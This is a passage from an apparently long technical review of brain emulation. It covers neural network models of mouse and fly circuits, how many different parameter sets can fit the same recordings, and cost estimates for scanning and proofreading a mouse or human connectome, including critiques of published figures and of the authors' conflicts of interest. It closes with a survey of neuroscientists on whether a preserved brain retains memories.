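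The model also predicted responses to kinds of image it had never trained on. After training on 16 minutes of a new mouse's responses to natural video, it scored above 0.55 on drifting striped patches, even though models trained on natural videos usually do badly on artificial patterns.

The model also captured some information about anatomy. Wang and colleagues used its description of each neuron's responses in the MICrONS mouse to predict which of 11 cell types the neuron belonged to. They were right 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. Some of this accuracy could have come from image quality, which varies with a cell's depth, but the responses still improved the predictions after the team controlled for depth.

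For that mouse, the typical score in each session was between 0.58 and 0.76, so the model explained roughly a third to just over half of the predictable variation in activity (the square of the score). The rest may depend on signals from other parts of the brain and on internal states that running speed and pupil size don't capture.

The bigger limitation is that the model's neurons don't send signals to one another. Each one combines features from the shared core, so silencing one has no effect on the others. In the fly model, silencing a neuron can change the behaviour of the whole circuit, and Shiu and colleagues tested many such predictions. By the 2008 roadmap's definition, the mouse network is a simulation of part of the visual system. It covers only mice watching a screen with their heads held still, and it couldn't help predict how an injury to one group of neurons would affect the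 rest.

### A human-scale model built from brain scans

Jianfeng Feng's team at Fudan University in Shanghai developed the Digital Twin Brain, a model of 86 billion neurons based on structural and diffusion MRI. Positron emission tomography (PET), which detects a radioactive tracer in the body, helps set the density of synapses. Its neurons are simple integrate-and-fire units. The largest version had 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron, whereas a real cortical neuron receives thousands.

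The program generates individual connections at random from regional averages. The team then adjusts the parameters until the simulated blood-oxygen signal follows the one measured in a person's brain. The two signals match closely when the person is resting, and the team has also reproduced some responses during a visual task.

A close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team fitted the model to the measured signal. The model could help researchers study how activity spreads between regions, but it contains no information about the connections that store a person's memories. Zanichelli and colleagues reasonably describe human-scale simulations as feasibility tests. These simulations show that computers can run a network of this size, but not that MRI and PET can provide the data needed to specify it.

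### Why different parameters fit the same data

A model can match every recording and still have the wrong parameters. Suppose a neuron receives signals from two others, A and B. Its total input is

w_A s_A(t) + w_B s_B(t)

where w_A and w_B are the strengths of the connections and s_A and s_B are the signals. If A and B always fire together during the recording, the two signals are the same, and the input becomes

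(w_A + w_B) s(t)

If A and B always fire together in a recording, strengths of 5 and 1 fit exactly as well as 3 and 3. A longer recording doesn't help unless A and B sometimes fire separately. When they do, the two models will make different predictions, perhaps in a situation the animal never met in the laboratory.

Stimulating A alone would settle the question. A wiring map would also help. If it showed 50 synapses from A and 10 from B, strengths of 5 and 1 would be much more plausible than 3 and 3.

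Some ambiguities are harmless. If a modeller doubles the strength of all a neuron's inputs and also doubles the gap between its resting voltage and its threshold, the neuron still fires at exactly the same times under any input. The change only rescales the voltages, which the definition of emulation allows.

Very different models of a real circuit can produce similar normal activity. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that controls stomach movements in lobsters and crabs. Hundreds of thousands of them produced a realistic rhythm, with very different synapse strengths and ion channels. Versions that behave alike under normal conditions can respond differently to a change such as a rise in temperature, so an emulation that matched only normal activity might fail when its circumstances changed.

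Combining a wiring map with a few recordings could remove much of the ambiguity. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar tested this in 2025 with pairs of artificial networks. Both networks in a pair had the same wiring, but the second had to learn the properties of the first's neurons. Training the second network to do the same task often left its internal activity different from the first's. Training it to match recordings from a small subset of the first's neurons could make the activity of the other neurons match too. This is encouraging for large brains, in which nobody can record every neuron. However, the researchers had a perfect wiring map and the right equations for the neurons, and no one has either for a mouse.

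Knowing what a circuit does can also narrow the range of possible models. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled tens of thousands of neurons in the fly's visual system. They gave all neurons of the same type the same properties, which left only 734 unknown parameters, and trained the network to detect motion. The simulated neurons then behaved much like real ones recorded by other laboratories. The method works well for vision, where researchers have a good idea of the circuit's task. It would be much harder to apply to the parts of a human brain that store memories or plan for the future.

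### Is a molecularly annotated scan enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap relies on a sufficiently detailed scan of a preserved brain. The best argument for this approach is that any lasting difference between two neurons must have a physical basis, such as their shape, synapses, receptors or ion channels. If fixation preserves these features, a good enough scan should reveal them.

The fly models support this view more than their failures might suggest. They reproduced several reflexes from little more than synapse counts and predicted transmitters. Many of their mistakes came from missing or incorrect information that better labels could supply, such as gap junctions, neuropeptides and the correct transmitter of an inhibitory neuron. Correcting these mistakes would not require a recording of the scanned fly.

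But modellers also need data from living cells to interpret a scan. If a scan shows that a neuron has twice as many potassium channels as its neighbour, for example, they can learn how that changes the neuron's firing only from living cells. Even the fly model with one free parameter used a resting voltage, threshold and time constants from earlier research on living neurons. None of these tests therefore supports building a model from scans alone, but they leave open whether a scan of one brain, combined with general rules from other brains, would be enough.

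### Learning the rules from small animals

Zanichelli and colleagues want to learn those rules from small animals. They would use the wiring to choose which neurons to stimulate, then measure an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others. Modellers could then look for rules that predict the effectome from the scan.

The worm experiments are the strongest argument for stimulating neurons as well as mapping their wiring and recording their activity. They revealed signals that nobody would have predicted from the wiring, and models fitted only to passive recordings can be wrong in ways that only stimulation reveals. MICrONS adds recordings from a mammal, but it has no comparable stimulation experiments, and its neurons were mostly recorded in different sessions. It is therefore easier to use for finding broad patterns, such as the tendency of similar neurons to connect,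 than for measuring how strongly one neuron influences another.

The main risk is that rules from small animals won't transfer to people. For example, a rule for glutamate learned only from flies would give many human connections the wrong sign. Experiments on mice and on living slices of human tissue could reveal some of these errors, but they could not test how the rules work together across a whole human brain.

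Both sides of this disagreement would scan a human brain without recording all its neurons. They differ mainly over how much activity researchers need to measure in living brains first. The zebrafish project could provide a good test. Researchers could build one model from the scan and existing rules and another that also uses recordings from the same fish, then see which better predicts activity not used to build either one. For now, the evidence favours recording and stimulating small animals, because no model built mainly from a scan has come close to reproducing the activity of a whole brain.

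### Could recordings from outside the head train a copy?

A third possibility is to skip the scan and train a neural network on enough EEG, MEG or MRI data from a living person. The network might then behave like the person even if it worked differently internally. This would be by far the safest method for the subject, and some people might consider such a copy adequate.

The best evidence that activity data can yield a working model comes from the mouse network. Wang and colleagues trained it on activity alone, but it could predict responses to new kinds of image and captured some information about anatomy. Because the mice shared a core network, the model also needed much less data from each new mouse. A network trained on thousands of people might likewise need only a modest amount of data from each person.

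However, the mouse network had recordings of single neurons, which no method can make from outside the head.

Pooling data from many people doesn't solve this, because it mainly teaches the network what they have in common. A copy of one person also needs what is unique to them, including memories they may never recall during a recording. The network could fill these gaps with plausible guesses, as a language model trained on a diary would. Its behaviour might then be convincing in familiar situations but wrong where a missing memory mattered.

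Researchers could use existing technology to test whether recordings of a mouse's brain contain information about a memory it isn't using at the time. They could teach a mouse to find its way through a maze, record its brain only while it did other things, and train a network on those recordings. If the network chose the right path through the maze more reliably than networks trained on mice that had never learned it, the recordings must have contained information about the memory.

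## Cost estimates and expert surveys on scanning whole mammalian brains

Nobody has scanned a whole mammalian brain at synaptic resolution. Scan time can be calculated from the brain's volume and the microscope's speed, but the cost is much less certain. Published estimates for a mouse brain range from about $100 million to over $20 billion, mostly because of different assumptions about proofreading.

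### Voxels, years and exabytes

A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels that are 10 nm on each side. If a mouse brain's volume is rounded up to 500 mm³, a scan has

500 × 10¹⁵ = 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels

At two bytes per voxel, that is one exabyte, or a million terabytes. Abbott, Bock and colleagues, in *The Mind of a Mouse* (2020), give the same figure. A multi-beam electron microscope that averages 200 million voxels a second would take

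5 × 10¹⁷ / (2 × 10⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 79 years

Twenty of these microscopes would take about four years. The table repeats the calculation for a human brain.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 500 mm³ | 1,200,000 mm³ |
| Voxels at 10 nm on each side | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Data at two bytes per voxel | 1 exabyte | 2,400 exabytes |
| Time with one microscope | 79 years | 190,000 years |
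| Microscopes needed to finish in ten years | 8 | 19,000 |

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that scanning a human brain would take about 30,000 microscopes running for a decade. That estimate is consistent with an average of about 127 million voxels a second per microscope, which is within their range of 100 to 200 million.

Real projects have been slower. The multi-beam microscope took 326 days to image the cubic millimetre of human cortex, averaging about 67 million voxels a second. At that speed, one microscope would need over 230 years to image a mouse brain.

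Cutting the tissue also takes time. Collins and colleagues describe a machine that cuts over 4,000 slices a day and collects them on tape. Each slice is 40 nm thick and about 1 mm² in area, so one machine would need 8.6 years to cut a mouse brain. With larger slices of 3 × 3 mm, 200 machines could cut a mouse brain in two days, but they would need more than 11 years for a human brain.

Storage is a smaller problem for a mouse. Collins and colleagues use a 2023 hard-disk price of $11 per terabyte, at which an exabyte costs $11 million. Their total is under $1 million because they assume 18 nm voxels and one byte per voxel, which reduces the data almost twelvefold. Payne, of E11 Bio, estimates that keeping a mouse brain's raw images in the cloud would cost over $1 billion. A cloud provider's price probably covers years of electricity, maintenance and spare copies as well as the disks.

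For a human brain, the disks alone would cost about $26 billion. Collins and colleagues cite software that compresses electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making segmentation much worse. If it worked as well on a whole brain, and the project compressed the images as it made them, the disks would cost about $200 million.

### What $100 million of microscopes could scan

Collins and colleagues compared electron microscopy with expansion microscopy by estimating how quickly $100 million worth of instruments for each method could scan a brain. The table gives their results, with one correction.

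| Method | Price per microscope | Number of microscopes | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission electron microscope, as used for MICrONS | $250,000 | 400 | 3.75 years | 9,000 years |
| Multi-beam electron microscope, 61 beams | $4 million | 25 | 17.5 years | 42,000 years |
| Beam-deflection electron microscope | $500,000 | 200 | about 1 year | about 2,400 years |
| Swept light sheet, tissue expanded 24-fold | $104,000 | 962 | 2 months | about 390 years |
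| Lattice light sheet, tissue expanded 4.5-fold | $300,000 | 333 | 5 days | 34 years |

The beam-deflection microscope steers its beam across nine neighbouring tiles before it has to move the slice. Its developers projected that four of these microscopes could image 1 mm³ in 37 days. At that rate, 200 of them would take 370 days (1.01 years) to image a mouse brain. Collins and colleagues give 0.69 years because they made a division error, which is easy to find in their supplementary calculations.

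Both light-sheet results are hypothetical, since they combine a microscope from one study with an expansion method from another. The lattice light-sheet system has imaged the olfactory bulb of a mouse brain, expanded twofold. The gel breaks down under ultraviolet light, so the microscope can image the top layer, dissolve it and move on to the next. The images were good enough to reconstruct axons, but not some dendrites and synapses.

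Collins and colleagues assume that 4.5-fold expansion would solve this by shrinking the effective voxels to 12.4 × 12.4 × 30 nm. But resolution also depends on the microscope's blur. If the blur is about 250 nm wide, 4.5-fold expansion reduces it only to about 56 nm in the original tissue, which is wider than the thinnest axons. Researchers using LICONN expanded tissue about 16-fold to trace dense wiring. At that expansion, the brain's volume would be 45 times as large as at 4.5-fold, so the five-day scan would take nearly eight months. Larger voxels could shorten the scan somewhat, but the advantage over electron microscopes would still be much smaller than in the table. Collins and colleagues call their voxel-based figures best-case scenarios.

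Two of the three authors work for organisations with an interest in the subject. Todd Huffman is at E11 Bio, which is developing a form of expansion microscopy. Randal Koene is at the Carboncopies Foundation, which asks for donations in its newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025). The division error, however, favours electron microscopy, a rival to expansion microscopy.

The $100 million would buy only the microscopes. Collins and colleagues expect an electron microscopy map of a mouse brain to cost at least several hundred million dollars, including staff, storage and processing. They think such a map is feasible within about a decade if software becomes able to trace neurons without human help. They suggest that expansion microscopy might be ready for a human brain in 25 to 50 years, but describe this as highly uncertain.

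### Billions of dollars for proofreading

Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research, published *Scaling up connectomics* in 2023. The report recommends a complete mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. It estimates that correcting the automatic reconstruction by hand would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time.

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) summarises the Wellcome report's cost estimates. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. Payne, who draws on the same report, adds about $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images.

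Spread over 70 million neurons, 100,000 person-years is about three hours per neuron. Other estimates of the time needed per neuron differ widely:

| Time per neuron | Basis | Total for a mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| About half an hour | The female fly map | 17,000 person-years |
| About 3 hours | Wellcome's total | 100,000 person-years |
| 40 hours | Schons's figure for a mouse neuron | 1.4 million person-years |

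Part of the gap between the last two rows may come from the cerebellum, which contains about 52 million of the mouse's neurons, most of them small. But even if those neurons took no time, the other 18 million, at 40 hours each, would take 360,000 person-years. Schons also puts the current cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000, or $70 billion for the whole brain. Wellcome's estimate, in the billions, may therefore be too low for 2023 methods.

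Finding enough people would also be difficult. Finishing 100,000 person-years of proofreading in a decade would take 10,000 people working full-time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

### The $100 million projection

Schons argues that expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER have together made it possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

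The published speed of PATHFINDER doesn't support such a low price by itself. Schons reports that it can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, a 500 mm³ brain would take

5 × 10¹¹ / 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours

or about 3,700 person-years. Wellcome's totals imply a cost of $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, so proofreading alone would cost roughly $260–780 million. To stay within $100 million, barcodes or better software would have to eliminate most of the remaining work.

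Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons gives a more plausible estimate. If proofreading becomes almost fully automatic, the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Later ones would cost tens of millions, because the project would already own the microscopes.

Payne predicted in December 2024 that the cost of a mouse connectome could fall at least 100-fold within five years. A 100-fold drop from the Wellcome figures would bring the total to roughly $80–220 million. But Payne works for E11 Bio, whose barcoding method would provide much of the saving, and Payne's article appeals for partners. Schons, who led the project behind the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, relies partly on E11 Bio's work, so the two low estimates are not independent. Wellcome also has an interest in the field as a funder, but its high estimate of the proofreading cost makes a mouse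 connectome harder to justify, at least until better software exists.

For a human brain, Schons multiplies the mouse costs by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for a first connectome. The estimated 19,000 to 30,000 multi-beam microscopes, at $4 million each, would cost a similar $76–120 billion. A human emulation would need far more than a connectome, yet Schons's optimistic budget for the first one is only tens of billions of dollars, with completion by the late 2040s. Schons allows that it could cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer.

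The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 per neuron for recent small-animal projects, a 165-fold drop over roughly four decades. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a further 10,000-fold drop, to about one cent per neuron.

### Progress and funding by 2026

The largest complete brain map published by September 2026 was of a fly brain, and a mouse brain has more than 10,000 times the volume. If multi-beam microscopes gained the roughly sevenfold speedup that SmartEM offers, one machine could scan a mouse brain in about 11 years instead of 79. That would make imaging much cheaper, but imaging was already a small part of Wellcome's total cost estimate.

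E11 Bio plans to increase its imaged volume tenfold each year, which would bring it to only about 0.1 mm³ in 2026. Reaching that target would be weak evidence that mapping a whole mouse brain is feasible by 2030, because a block that small doesn't test whether the software can follow axons across a whole brain.

The largest funding programme that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. Its budget is larger than Schons's $100 million estimate for a whole mouse brain, although much of it pays for developing methods.

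Wellcome has also begun to fund the goal through a 2024 grant, *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, which supports work towards complete vertebrate and mammalian brain maps. In 2026 The Transmitter reported on a separate $19 million effort to expand connectome technology. Given this funding and the size of recent maps, Wellcome's target of 2033 to 2038 seems more plausible than a complete mouse connectome by 2030.

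### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain retains

A complete scan would help emulate a particular individual only if the preserved structure contains that individual's memories. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists on this question, conducted between August and October 2024. Thirty-three had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, or on related topics. The other 279 came from the abstract lists of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

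Several questions concerned an animal preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, under ideal conditions and without technical errors. The main answers were:

| Statement or question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, not molecular or subcellular details | 70.5% agreed |
| It would be theoretically possible to read at least one specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, including its molecules | 45.6% agreed; 32.1% disagreed |
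| Chance that the preserved brain keeps enough information to decode at least some long-term memories | Median 41% |
| Chance that an emulation could reproduce the animal's long-term memory, using its preserved structure and recordings from other members of its species | Median 40% |
| The same, with recordings from that animal as well | Median 62% |

The median was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so relatively few people gave an estimate near the median.

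Although 70.5% of respondents said that memories are not mainly stored in molecular details, a majority also thought that reading a memory would require the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. An ordinary electron microscope scan doesn't provide these, so agreement about synapses doesn't settle which instrument to use. One reason to doubt that such a scan is enough is that some dendritic spines in the hippocampus disappear when the tissue is cooled and return in the same places when it warms up, so something other than the visible spines must preserve their locations.

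Recordings from the same animal raised the median estimate for emulation by 22 percentage points. Many respondents therefore seem to think that general rules learned from other animals would miss something important about an individual. This supports recording an animal before scanning it, though respondents were judging a hypothetical experiment.

Some of the probabilities look rough. Reproducing an animal's long-term memory in an emulation should require much more information than decoding a few memories, yet the median probabilities for the two were almost identical. In written comments, some participants described their answers as "wild speculation".

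The sample also has weaknesses. Only 12.1% of the engram researchers and 7.3% of the COSYNE group responded, and about a quarter of those didn't finish. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, though, which should have limited how many people joined because of an interest in uploading. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on whether a preserved brain would keep decodable memories, but the medians were 30% for engram researchers and 50% for the others. With only 25 engram researchers completing it, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

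The survey's authors also have an interest in brain preservation. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, and Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* notes that Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote *The Future Loves You*, which argues for preserving the dying. But they published their questions in full, and the engram researchers' lower median does not support the case for preservation.

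The survey also asked when the first emulations would exist. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of a worm emulation by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. Schons is far more optimistic, predicting a mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. The Allen Institute's forecast for a fly or zebrafish has the same range of years as Schons's essay, so it may not be independent support.

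The survey's dates are less precise than they look, because participants had to choose from a fixed list that jumped from 2095 to 2125. They also answered before PATHFINDER appeared. Participants were very uncertain about when a human brain would be emulated. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200. Only 10.3% of respondents thought the chance of it ever happening was below 10%.
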